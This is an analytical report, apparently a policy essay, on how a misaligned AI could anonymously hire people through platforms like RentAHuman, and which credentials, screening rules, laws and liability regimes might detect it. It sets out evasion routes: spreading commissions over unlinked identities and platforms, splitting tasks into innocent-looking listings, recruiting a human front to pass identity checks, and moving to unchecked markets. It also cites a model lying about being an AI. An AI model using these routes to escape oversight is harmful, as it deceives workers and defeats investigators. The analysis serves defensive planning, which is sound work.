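The credentials still have a use, since agents that exceed their users' instructions are likely to be far more common than AIs with no principal. But if those agents misbehaved less, that would not be evidence that the credentials had made anonymous commissioning harder.

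### Proving that a customer is a person

Platforms could ask human customers for their names, as banks do. They could instead ask for a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person that does not reveal who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) as a way for people to show that they are not bots without giving up their anonymity online.

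An issuer gives each person at most one credential. To enforce this, it might inspect a passport or ask people to appear in person. The World project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. Because the limit applies to each issuer separately, a person could have three credentials from three issuers.

The credential contains a secret that stays on the person's phone. When David joins a courier platform, his phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. David gets the same pseudonym every time he uses that platform, so if the platform bans him, he can't return as someone else with the same credential. He gets a different pseudonym on another platform, and the two platforms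 can't match them, even with the issuer's help.

Proof of personhood would make it harder for an AI to open many accounts on one platform. If the platform accepts one issuer and allows one account per credential, ten accounts require credentials from ten different people. An AI can invent ten customers in a few seconds, but it would have to persuade or deceive ten people into letting it use their credentials.

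Across several platforms, however, the privacy protection would help the AI. In the earlier example, splitting 200 commissions among ten unlinked identities instead of one cut the average number uncovered from 173 to 36. An AI could get those ten identities by using one person's personhood credential on ten platforms. If every platform accepted three issuers and the person had a credential from each, the AI would have 30 pseudonyms, and the average would fall to about 13 unless payment records linked the pseudonyms.

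A personhood credential also does not show who is directing the task. Its holder might be ordering a delivery for themselves, for an employer or for an AI. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use the credentials to vouch for AI agents. A platform would then know that some person had vouched for the agent, but not who it was or whether they were paying attention.

The platform also can't be sure that the person using a credential is the one who received it. It may be a borrowed identity, lent or sold by its owner. Issuers can set short expiry dates, and a phone can require a face scan before it releases a proof. These measures work best against theft, because an owner who lends a credential willingly can renew it and scan their face whenever the AI needs them to.

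Above all, a personhood credential doesn't make customers accountable for what they commission. It proves only that they are human, so a customer who shows no other credential and pays in a way that hides their name may still be anonymous.

| What the requester shows | What the platform learns | What an investigator can find |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp registration | The A-corp's number, and perhaps its owner if the records are public | The owner, from the registry |
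| AULA registration | The agent's authority and its principal | The principal, from the registrar |
| Personhood credential | That the requester has a real person's credential | Possibly nobody, unless payment records help |
| Verified name | The name on the identity document | That person, if the document is genuine |

A courier platform that wanted both privacy and accountability could let human customers use pseudonyms while an independent registrar kept their real names under seal. The platform would see only the pseudonym, but a court could order the registrar to reveal the name after an incident. This is roughly the arrangement that A-corps offer the owners of agents. It would give up the main promise of personhood credentials, however, because the registrar would have a list of everyone's real names. Whether people would trust a registrar with that list depends on privacy and on who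 controls the issuers.

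## What hiring platforms allow, screen and tell workers

Agent credentials only help on platforms that ask for them, and most hiring platforms don't. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, lets an agent register with a name and an email address. Older platforms such as Upwork and TaskRabbit expect customers to be people or companies, but they ask more of workers than of customers.

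### How an agent joins RentAHuman

The software engineer Alex Liteplo built RentAHuman in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). More than 145,000 people offered their services within days. By December, RentAHuman claimed over 787,000 profiles on its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*.

There is far less work than that suggests. In March, Becher reported about 11,300 open jobs for 590,000 workers, and Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500. The number of open jobs may also be misleading, because a single listing can hire up to 500 people. In February the homepage advertised 12,049 jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings with exactly that many places for workers in total.

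The documentation for RentAHuman's agent software, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, describes two ways for an agent to join. The agent can register itself with a name and an email address and get a working key immediately, or it can generate a pairing code that a human operator enters on the site to link the agent to the operator's account. The documentation recommends self-registration as the fastest route because it needs no human.

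Each agent also gets a cryptographic identity, based on the same kind of linked keys as an agent credential. This identity doesn't show who is behind the agent, and the agent can create another with one command. An AI needs many identities to keep its commissions apart. It can get them for free on RentAHuman, so the obstacle is finding payment methods that don't link them.

Payment is the stronger check. When an agent with a standard account hires someone directly, it receives a link to a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, and someone must pay before the job goes ahead. Enterprise customers can pay afterwards. If David's agent registered under an invented name but paid with his card, an investigator could still find him through the card company.

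Payments on RentAHuman may have become easier to trace. In March, Becher listed cryptocurrency as a payment option. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a July commentary by an Iranian lawyer who joined as a worker, found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. But the agent software can still message workers and look up their crypto wallet addresses, so an agent could find a worker on the site and then pay them directly.

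Sometimes a requester may not need to pay. Mehta and Deshkumar wanted to see how the site worked, so one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed in their sample, 35 showed no worker hired. They suspect that many requesters get small tasks done this way, though requesters can also close a listing for other reasons. An AI without a bank card could get some small tasks done for free, but probably not a long drive or a day's work.

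### What the older platforms' terms allow

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has let requesters post tasks through software since 2005. Its *Participation Agreement* covers anyone who accesses the site, "including by automated means", and requires users to declare that they are at least 18 and have authority to bind themselves or their company. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* makes users responsible for any script or automation tool they use, so a person or company must answer for a program that posts tasks. Amazon is much stricter about workers who use bots to complete tasks, and may close their accounts and keep their earnings.

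Upwork, Fiverr and TaskRabbit were stricter about software: the terms they published in 2025 had general bans on bots, aimed largely at programs that copy a site's content. Upwork did let approved developers connect through its API. An agent that clicked through one of these websites using David's login would probably break the rules, even if every job it posted was lawful.

Their rules on sharing accounts are also written for human users. Upwork told users not to share passwords but let companies give each team member a separate login. Fiverr allowed one account per person. TaskRabbit let a client authorise someone else to book or direct a worker, and held the client to whatever that person asked for. TaskRabbit's rule works well if a client's sister lets in a plumber while the client is away, but it's unclear whether it would cover software acting for the client.

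| Platform | Can software be the requester? | What the requester usually shows | What the worker usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Yes, and the account holder is responsible | An Amazon account and a payment method | Tax details, and identity documents if Amazon asks |
| Upwork | With permission | A payment method, which workers can see is verified | Often a government ID and a selfie or video call |
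| Fiverr | General ban on bots | An email address and a payment method | Often a government ID |
| TaskRabbit | General ban on bots | Contact details and a card | Identity details and, in the US, a criminal background check |
| RentAHuman | Yes, by design | A name and an email address, then a payment | A profile, with optional verification |

The law firm Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* warns that if an agent can't bind its user to a platform's terms, the platform may remove the agent and hold the company that built it liable for unauthorised access. That gives developers a reason to record their users' consent. But a platform has to identify the agent before it can find the developer, and it may never notice an agent that behaves like a human customer.

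### The 303 listings of February 2026

On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every publicly visible RentAHuman listing. The ID the platform's server gave each account showed how the requester had connected. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol.

Ninety-nine listings therefore came through channels built for software, yet the platform's data labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all of those 99. RentAHuman already had data on the channel each listing came through, which is a more reliable sign of who might be hiring than the label, and could have shown it to workers.

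Some of the 99 listings may have come from people, who can also use an API, and the count would miss any AI that used a website. But nobody seems to have been reading some of these listings carefully. One system posted seven that asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answers to a web address, where software would collect them. Some of the addresses used a number that always points to the computer opening it, so a worker who opened one would have reached their own machine.

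Mehta and Deshkumar each read all the listings and then sorted the ones that raised a security concern into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier with location data attached |
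| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account along with hundreds of others |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Get around a login check |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a crypto exchange through the requester's link |

The median price of $25 covers all the listings, including harmless ones, but excludes two joke offers of about $1 million each. Most of the suspicious work paid less. Human requesters were probably behind much of it, and this kind of abuse is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research showing that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse.

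### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple rules could have caught these listings. Six rules checked for signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords or contact through WhatsApp, and a seventh checked for jobs that offered many places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted all but one as correct. They concluded that basic screening could stop the most blatant abuse, and that the platform did not appear to do any.

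That result makes screening look more accurate than it would be in practice. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same listings, so they already knew what the rules needed to catch. A fair test would use new listings. The labels also weren't entirely independent of the rules. One researcher had initially marked two listings as borderline, and the researchers agreed to label them security-relevant only after the rules had flagged them. Without those two, the score would have been 49 correct flags and three false positives.

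The count of 51 is also hard to reconcile with the study's six classes, which add up to 35 listings. That leaves at least 16 of the supposedly correct flags in no class, or 18 if the table double-counts the two listings that belong to two classes each. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Both researchers labelled the request to bring David a cold Pepsi as security-relevant, classing it as reconnaissance or delivery. An agent's request that a stranger meet a named person at an exact time could be part of something sinister, but this job was apparently just to deliver a soft drink. A platform that blocked every listing counted as a correct flag in this study would also block some harmless errands.

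The false-positive rate is also uncertain. One of the 252 listings counted as harmless was wrongly flagged (0.4%), but with so few mistakes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%, or from one to around 200 false alarms per 10,000 harmless listings. Mehta and Deshkumar also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of mistakes.

The results depend heavily on the rule about many places at low pay, which flagged 35 of the 52 listings. A requester could avoid this rule by splitting one job for 100 people into 100 separate jobs. The other six rules would still have caught the remaining 17 listings, plus any of the 35 they also flagged. Mehta and Deshkumar expect sophisticated requesters to reword their listings too, which a language model can do in seconds.

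For comparison, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) used keyword rules to find what requesters on RentAHuman wanted workers to submit, then checked the results against labels from people who hadn't seen the rules' output. The rules found 89% of requests for photographs but only 10% of requests for proof of the worker's identity. The two studies looked for different things, so these rates don't measure how well a platform could detect abuse. But they suggest that keyword rules work only when requesters use predictable words.

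A patient AI can avoid screening more simply by posting only innocent-looking jobs. In an example from JURIST, a user tells an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to report which car is parked on a street at night. No listing mentions stalking, and only the agent and its user see all the answers.

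To catch this, a platform would have to compare the jobs. It could search for different listings that mention the same person or address, and for accounts that share a payment card. It could also limit how quickly each account posts, as Mehta and Deshkumar propose, or require a human to approve listings above a certain price or number of workers. These controls work better if the platform knows which accounts belong to the same requester. If the AI spreads the jobs over three platforms, each platform may see only one ordinary errand.

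### What workers have to prove

By 31 May, some listings on RentAHuman did carry a label identifying the requester as an agent. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings that day, all but one from RentAHuman, and excluded advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task. Of the remaining 779, 676 were labelled as having a human requester, 72 as having an agent or bot, and 31 as "other".

Users or the platform supplied the labels, and the public data offered no way to verify them. The agent listings also came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could change the total considerably. In the February study, about 24% of listings after launch week came through channels for software. At that rate, about 190 of the 779 listings would have come through those channels, far more than the 72 with an agent label. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it gives reason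 to doubt that the labels identified every automated requester.

RentAHuman's founder, Liteplo, agrees that people do most of the hiring. "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents," Liteplo told El País (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). This statement is fairly credible because it undercuts the site's marketing. Liteplo also said that users identify themselves as agents or humans, but YeckehZaare couldn't verify those labels.

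In October, a worker was paid $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, had hired the worker to try the platform. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Pérez Colomé found no explanation of what the film was for. The Porto job suggests that some workers will accept an odd request with no stated purpose.

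According to YeckehZaare, requesters asked for proof of identity in 241 of the 779 listings (30.9%). This could be anything that identified the individual worker, not necessarily an official document. They asked workers to use or verify a personal account in 24.4% of listings, and to prove where they had been in 10.7%. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled, so many workers may never have had to provide what requesters asked for.

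RentAHuman can be strict with workers. When JURIST's contributor registered from Iran, the company told them that jobs were not available there. It didn't cite a law, although sanctions and payment restrictions are likely reasons. On its homepage, it also tells requesters to check a worker's verification before hiring, but it doesn't tell workers to check the requester.

This imbalance has practical causes. Platforms have to send money to workers, so their payment companies need to know who the workers are. People who let a worker into their home also want to know that the worker is safe. Platforms also compete for paying customers. RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs, so a worker who insists on knowing the requester's name may lose the job to someone who doesn't ask.

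The imbalance matters for anonymous commissioning because checks on workers can't identify the requester. They may even help a misaligned AI, which could use the verification badges to choose reliable people. A more useful rule would require platforms to tell workers whether they have verified who is paying, without necessarily giving the name. A courier offered $25 could then see that the requester was unverified before deciding whether to take the job.

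### Telling workers that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

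If David's agent chats with a courier in Barcelona, it should therefore make clear that it is an AI. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so David doesn't have to add a notice himself. Listings are less clear, because the agent posts them before it talks to anybody. A company might also argue that workers should expect an AI on a site advertised as a place where AIs hire people, but that argument is hard to defend when most listings carry a human label.

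American law is patchier, and much of it protects customers rather than workers. Utah and Maine regulate businesses that use AI to deal with consumers, but on a hiring platform the AI is the customer and the worker is the seller, so these rules generally don't protect the worker. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment and other employment decisions, but that law is aimed at employment rather than one-off errands.

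California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services. That could plausibly cover an agent that pretends to be human to persuade a courier to sell their time. However, the law applies only if there is an intent to deceive, and it doesn't require platforms to look for bots.

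None of these laws requires anyone to tell the worker who the principal is. An agent could truthfully say "I'm an AI", and the courier still wouldn't know whom to sue if the money didn't arrive. The reverse can also happen. In Budapest, the sign named an AI, but the person paying was an artist.

A misaligned AI may also lie about what it is, as the model did in the TaskRabbit test. The EU rule could still have some effect, because it makes developers build disclosure into their products. A stolen copy of a model trained to disclose that it is an AI might continue to do so. But a capable misaligned model could stop disclosing, and anyone with the model's weights could train it not to disclose.

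### Who owes the worker money

JURIST argues that when an AI agent hires someone, contract law doesn't clearly settle who the worker's contract is with, because the agent isn't a legal person and can't intend to be bound. The other party might be the developer, the account owner or the platform. This probably overstates the problem for agents with a known user.

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. If David asks his sister to hire a courier, he owes the fee. American law doesn't generally treat a program as an agent in this sense, but nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. If David's program hires the courier, the law treats it more or less as his tool, so he still owes the fee.

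Responsibility is harder to assign if the AI agent hires three couriers when David wanted one. When a human agent exceeds their instructions, the principal is still bound if the principal gave others good reason to believe the agent had authority. A court might apply similar reasoning to David, who gave his AI agent a login and a card. He might then have a claim against the agent's developer, but the couriers shouldn't have to wait for him to settle it.

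If there is no principal, the courier has nobody to sue. Money already in escrow would protect them, since a third party can release it without knowing whose it was. But a worker who gets paid has little reason to find out who hired them.

Employment law could in some cases push workers to find out who hired them, because a worker who claims employment rights needs to name an employer. JURIST notes that the more precisely a program tells workers what to do, the stronger their claim to be employees or something close to it. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled so much of their work. Courts in Amsterdam and France have since ruled the other way in similar disputes. Few workers would bother to bring a claim over a single errand.

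### Krook's proposals for criminal liability

Criminal law can already hold someone responsible for a crime carried out through an unwitting helper. Krook recounts an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, because she didn't know about the poison.

If an AI takes Saunders's place, responsibility passes to software that no court can convict. If a human user ordered the crime, prosecutors can pursue that user instead. Krook expects the user to be liable even if the agent commits a larger crime than the user had in mind, provided it is of the same kind. Chat logs could serve as evidence. But the user would not be liable for an unrelated crime they neither intended nor foresaw. If an AI acts on nobody's behalf, there is no user to prosecute.

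Krook wants to close this gap by extending liability to three groups. Users and workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Anyone who deliberately bypassed an AI's safeguards would commit a separate offence. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and would have corporate governance duties. Krook also considers making the AI itself criminally responsible but finds this impractical.

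Liability would give users a reason to supervise their agents. David might set a weekly spending limit or read the list of jobs before his agent posts them. This could prevent many of the accidents that happen when an agent goes beyond its instructions. But if users were liable for everything an agent did, careful people might stop using agents for harmless errands. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on which risks count as common knowledge.

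Developers can do more than users to stop a model from hiring people for harmful ends, because they train it, can monitor how customers use it, and can guard the weights against theft. Developers can no longer monitor a copy once it is running elsewhere, but having to pay for the damage it causes would still give them a reason to invest in security beforehand.

The proposal is hardest on workers. Krook notes that under current law, a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may already have a guilty state of mind. Strict liability could also punish a worker who asked and was told a convincing lie, as happened in the TaskRabbit test. If the law holds workers responsible, it should at least protect those who relied on a platform's check of the requester.

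The three groups leave out the hiring platform, which is often better placed than the worker to find out who is paying. It can compare accounts, hold the money and refuse a job. Because it controls its own API, it could also reject any listing without a verified principal. The A-corp proposal comes closer to using these powers, since it could make platforms liable too.

### Whom liability would deter

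An AI with no accountable principal can't go to prison, and a fine has little effect if the AI has no property in its own name. It could lose its accounts and computing power, but people would shut those down once they discovered it, regardless of criminal law. The AI therefore already has every reason to avoid discovery, and the threat of liability adds almost no further deterrent.

Liability would have to constrain the AI through the humans around it. It could make workers and platforms more careful, which would raise p in the detection formula (the chance of detecting any one commission). If p rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, the chance of at least one detection over 200 independent commissions would rise from 18% to 70%. Nobody knows whether liability would have an effect that large, but even a small change in how people treat each job could matter when a plan involves hundreds of them.

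Refusing the job does little to stop the AI unless some of the workers who refuse also report it. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of 29 applications per listing. Suppose a listing warns that nobody has verified the requester, and each of those 29 people has a 90% chance of refusing the job for that reason. If they decide independently, there is still a 95% chance that at least one would take it. The others will report the listing only if the platform makes reporting easy and somebody reads the reports.

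Strict liability could discourage reports. A courier who realises on Friday that Tuesday's parcel was part of a crime might delete the messages and keep quiet if they would be treated as an offender, but call the police if they would be treated as a witness. A rule that protected workers who came forward promptly would avoid this, and would probably do more to expose an AI's plan than prosecuting the people it had fooled.

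The threat of prison is most likely to deter people who knowingly help an AI, such as someone who rents servers for it in their own name. An AI can offer that person money and promise to keep their role secret, but the person would still be the one to face any charges.

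## Borrowed identities and unchecked channels

A requester can get around all the checks described so far in two ways. One is to use a borrowed identity, whether rented, bought or stolen. American courts have already jailed people for helping strangers overseas pass as someone else. The other is displacement, which means hiring where nobody checks. Nobody has documented an AI doing either to gain power, but people have done both for years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

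### What a verified account costs

One of the cheapest checks a platform can make is to text a code to a new customer's phone. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the University of Cambridge in December 2025, describes a market in which vendors with large banks of SIM cards defeat this check by selling verifications individually. The Cambridge team identified 17 vendors, picked the ten with the most web traffic and used four at a time to build a price index. According to the abstract of their paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the index covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

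In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Prices also varied by platform, averaging $0.11 worldwide on LinkedIn, where recruiters look for staff, and $1.02 on WhatsApp. WhatsApp and Telegram show other users the account's phone number, so a buyer who wants to look local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram.

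When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block.

Ten accounts at the average American price would cost $2.60. If only 21% of attempts worked, the buyer would need about 48, which would cost about $12. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). An AI that could afford $5,000 of errands could easily afford even Japanese prices. But a text message only verifies a phone, so the AI would still need a person if the platform also required a passport and a matching face.

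AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in accounts on Outlier, a company that pays people to help train AI models. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a European account is worth money to somebody in Kenya or India. Some account owners let another person do the work and split the wage with them.

The reporters posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account in that resident's name. They stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. They also tried to buy a finished account for $70. After they paid, the seller wanted another $30, then another $50, and never handed over the account. They then advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings. One applicant replied that a Canadian owner was already giving him half.

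Much of this evidence comes from sellers' claims about themselves. One said he prepared ten accounts a day, which the reporters couldn't confirm. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which is more believable because it was bad for his business. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor and monitors behaviour for fraud, but didn't directly answer whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. These accounts were also for workers, whom platforms usually check more carefully than requesters.

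### North Korea's remote workers

The North Korean government runs the largest known scheme built on borrowed identities. Thousands of its IT workers, many of them in China and Russia, take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names and send most of their pay home. According to a 2022 US advisory, together they earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their problem resembles that of an AI without a principal. They can do the job from anywhere, but they can't collect a laptop in New Jersey or give a fingerprint in Georgia, so they pay Americans to do these things for them.

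In April 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described an operation that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote IT jobs at more than 100 companies. Employers posted laptops to what they thought were the workers' homes. The helpers who lived there kept the laptops running so the workers could control them from abroad. Kejia Wang, the American manager, supervised at least five other helpers and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Wang and one of these helpers also set up shell companies, whose accounts received millions of dollars from employers. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and the American helpers nearly $700,000.

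Other helpers lend their own names. The US Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men, one of them a serving soldier, who let overseas workers apply for jobs using their identities. The workers got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and had bank accounts in the men's names. Hiring platforms rarely check requesters this thoroughly. The soldier received at least $51,397 and the other two at least $3,450 and $4,500, together about 5% of the $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries.

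Brokers also supply stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent them, and managed as many as 871, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. He was sentenced to five years in prison.

### How investigators caught them, and what employers changed

The clues often came from comparing records after hiring. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes cases the security firm Huntress investigated this year. Two employees of one company had submitted photographs of the same Chinese identity card, recognizable by its physical damage. In six months of logs from a healthcare employer, three employees' accounts were busiest at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang.

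Detection was slow. The three men who lent their names between 2019 and 2022 pleaded guilty only in November 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions*. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for about 13 months before the FBI searched his home, and another helper, Erick Prince, took part for about four years (US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*). These are only the cases that investigators solved, and nobody knows how many others there are or how long they last.

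Employers have tightened their checks, and governments have urged them to go further. In July 2026 the United States and ten allied countries issued a joint alert to companies and online platforms, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The FBI's October notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), recommends asking applicants for several forms of identification or verifying them live. It also recommends that recruiters, managers and IT staff share what they notice, because several weak signs together may be reliable even though no single one is.

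But the same notice says that the workers have responded to better detection by paying for more help. Americans now appear on camera, attend interviews and take drug tests for them. The workers have also hired freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs on their behalf. Huntress's cases included jobs in sales and healthcare, so a company that scrutinises only its software developers could miss such applicants. No source gives the number of false applicants the new checks turn away, but the workers' willingness to pay for so much help suggests that the checks do hinder them.

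### The first helper

The FBI warns that North Korean workers find helpers by advertising fake jobs on popular job sites. Many of these look like small freelance tasks, such as keeping a laptop at home or doing an interview for someone else. The workers look for people who need money and won't ask questions. This is anonymous commissioning by a foreign government rather than an AI.

It also suggests how an AI might get past checks it can't pass itself. Suppose an AI with no principal can't open a bank account, but finds a marketplace that requires little more than an email address from requesters. It hires one person there, who opens an account using their own passport and face, registers a company and rents an office. The AI can then use ordinary platforms as if it were a small business, because every later check is of a real person with real documents. The helper can also recruit others,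 as Wang's role shows.

Strict identity checks at banks and job sites would do little good if an AI could use one lax marketplace to hire a person to deal with them on its behalf. This is the most damaging argument against relying on identity checks alone. The North Korean cases support most of its steps, but they don't show that an AI could find such a person and keep them working for months.

North Korea has advantages that an AI may lack. Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. The workers have also sometimes paid Americans to turn up and threaten companies that removed their accounts (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). An AI might struggle to build that kind of trust or fear at a distance. However, overseas workers made the first contact with the three men who lent their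 names, and a friendly AI with money probably wouldn't do much worse at this than a stranger in China.

The first helper also becomes a weak point. If that person's name is on every account, an investigator who finds one odd errand can use the name to find the others, so the AI would be safer with several helpers.

North Korea seems to face the same problem. The FBI says North Korea has moved to more laptop farms with fewer machines at each, so that losing one matters less. Each extra farm requires it to find, pay and keep quiet another person. In October 2024, searches at eight locations in the Wang case recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per location. In September 2026, raids on more than 40 homes in Texas recovered 187 devices, fewer than five per home. These two operations fit the FBI's account, but they are too few to establish a trend.

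### Markets that reopen

Displacement has the best evidence, because police have repeatedly closed illegal markets while researchers were tracking sales. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) followed 16 markets that sold mainly drugs and conservatively estimated their sales from customer reviews. The first big one, Silk Road, had sales of about $300,000 a day in early 2013. US authorities shut it down that October. Former administrators and sellers had a replacement running by early November, and by late January total sales across the markets were far higher than before the shutdown.

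In November 2014 police in the US and Europe closed the replacement and several other markets. Total sales were back to more than half their earlier level within weeks. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examined whether the same dealers had moved. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on the two main surviving ones four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. Some may have changed their names, so the true share could be higher. Yet sales began to recover after about two months and later passed their old peak.

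So the police apparently scared off many dealers without shrinking the trade for long. The trade's recovery matters more for an AI looking for workers, because the AI only needs a market where somebody will take the job.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found a similar pattern among "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest. More than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most. After a second wave of seizures in May 2023, every site returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

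Six weeks could still matter to an AI that expects a newer model to replace it soon. But a takedown would have to come at the right time, and police would need to know that a plan was under way.

Some unchecked markets sell borrowed identities. Huione Guarantee, a network of chat groups on the messaging app Telegram, handled at least $31 billion in sales of stolen data, social media accounts, money laundering and other services, mostly to scammers. After Telegram banned it in May 2025, its merchants moved to another market, Tudou, which closed in early 2026. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* reports that a third market, Xinbi, replaced its banned channels and now handles $35 million a day. Its author, Tom Robinson of the analytics company Elliptic, told The Hacker News (2026) that Telegram was no longer acting against such markets.

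Physical work is harder to buy this way, but some people accept it from strangers they can't identify. Russian intelligence officers are accused of using messaging apps to recruit Europeans for arson and vandalism, promising hundreds to thousands of euros, often in cryptocurrency (Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*). An Estonian security expert told OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* that this kind of mass recruitment rarely succeeds but costs very little. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports that Russia sacrifices competence for scale.

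### Money, witnesses, records and reliability

Defenders of the checks can reply that a borrowed identity costs money, creates a witness and leaves a record, and that unchecked channels offer fewer and less reliable workers. The evidence supports some of these points much better than others.

American helpers took a modest share, about 5% of the salaries in one case and the equivalent of roughly 14% of the proceeds in the Wang case. Christina Chapman, who hosted laptops and filled in identity forms, charged $176,850 (Fortune (2025)). An AI that trades successfully could afford that much.

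Witnesses have helped less than one might hope. The Justice Department has not credited a helper with reporting a scheme in any of its announcements. Knoot lied to investigators and destroyed evidence after the search. Somebody who knowingly lends a name has committed a crime and so has good reason to keep quiet, although all three men who lent theirs described, after pleading guilty, how the workers had contacted them. When an identity is stolen, the victim may become a witness instead. Employers reported the workers' wages to the tax authorities under the victims' names, so a victim might get a letter about income they never earned, though probably months later.

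The case for records is much stronger. Each scheme left delivery addresses, bank accounts, company registrations and tax filings, and prosecutors used them to connect people who might otherwise have looked unrelated. But this took years. If an AI could run its commissions within a few weeks, an investigation at that speed would begin after the plan had finished. Records can stop a plan only if somebody compares them while the accounts are still in use.

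The evidence on reliability is mixed. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid $100 for an account and got nothing. But larger markets have found ways to protect buyers without knowing who the sellers are. Silk Road held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, and Huione kept deposits from merchants to compensate customers the merchants cheated. An AI could rely on similar arrangements.

All of these markets deliver things that can be sent from a distance, such as drugs, stolen data or money, but an errand needs somebody in the right city on the right day. Even on RentAHuman, with its long list of workers, a parcel in San Francisco sat uncollected for two days. An unchecked market would probably have far fewer people in any one place, but nobody seems to have measured how many would do ordinary errands for an anonymous requester, or how often they would finish the job. This matters because, in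 the earlier calculation, moving 150 of 200 commissions to unchecked channels cut the chance of detection from 87% to 48%.

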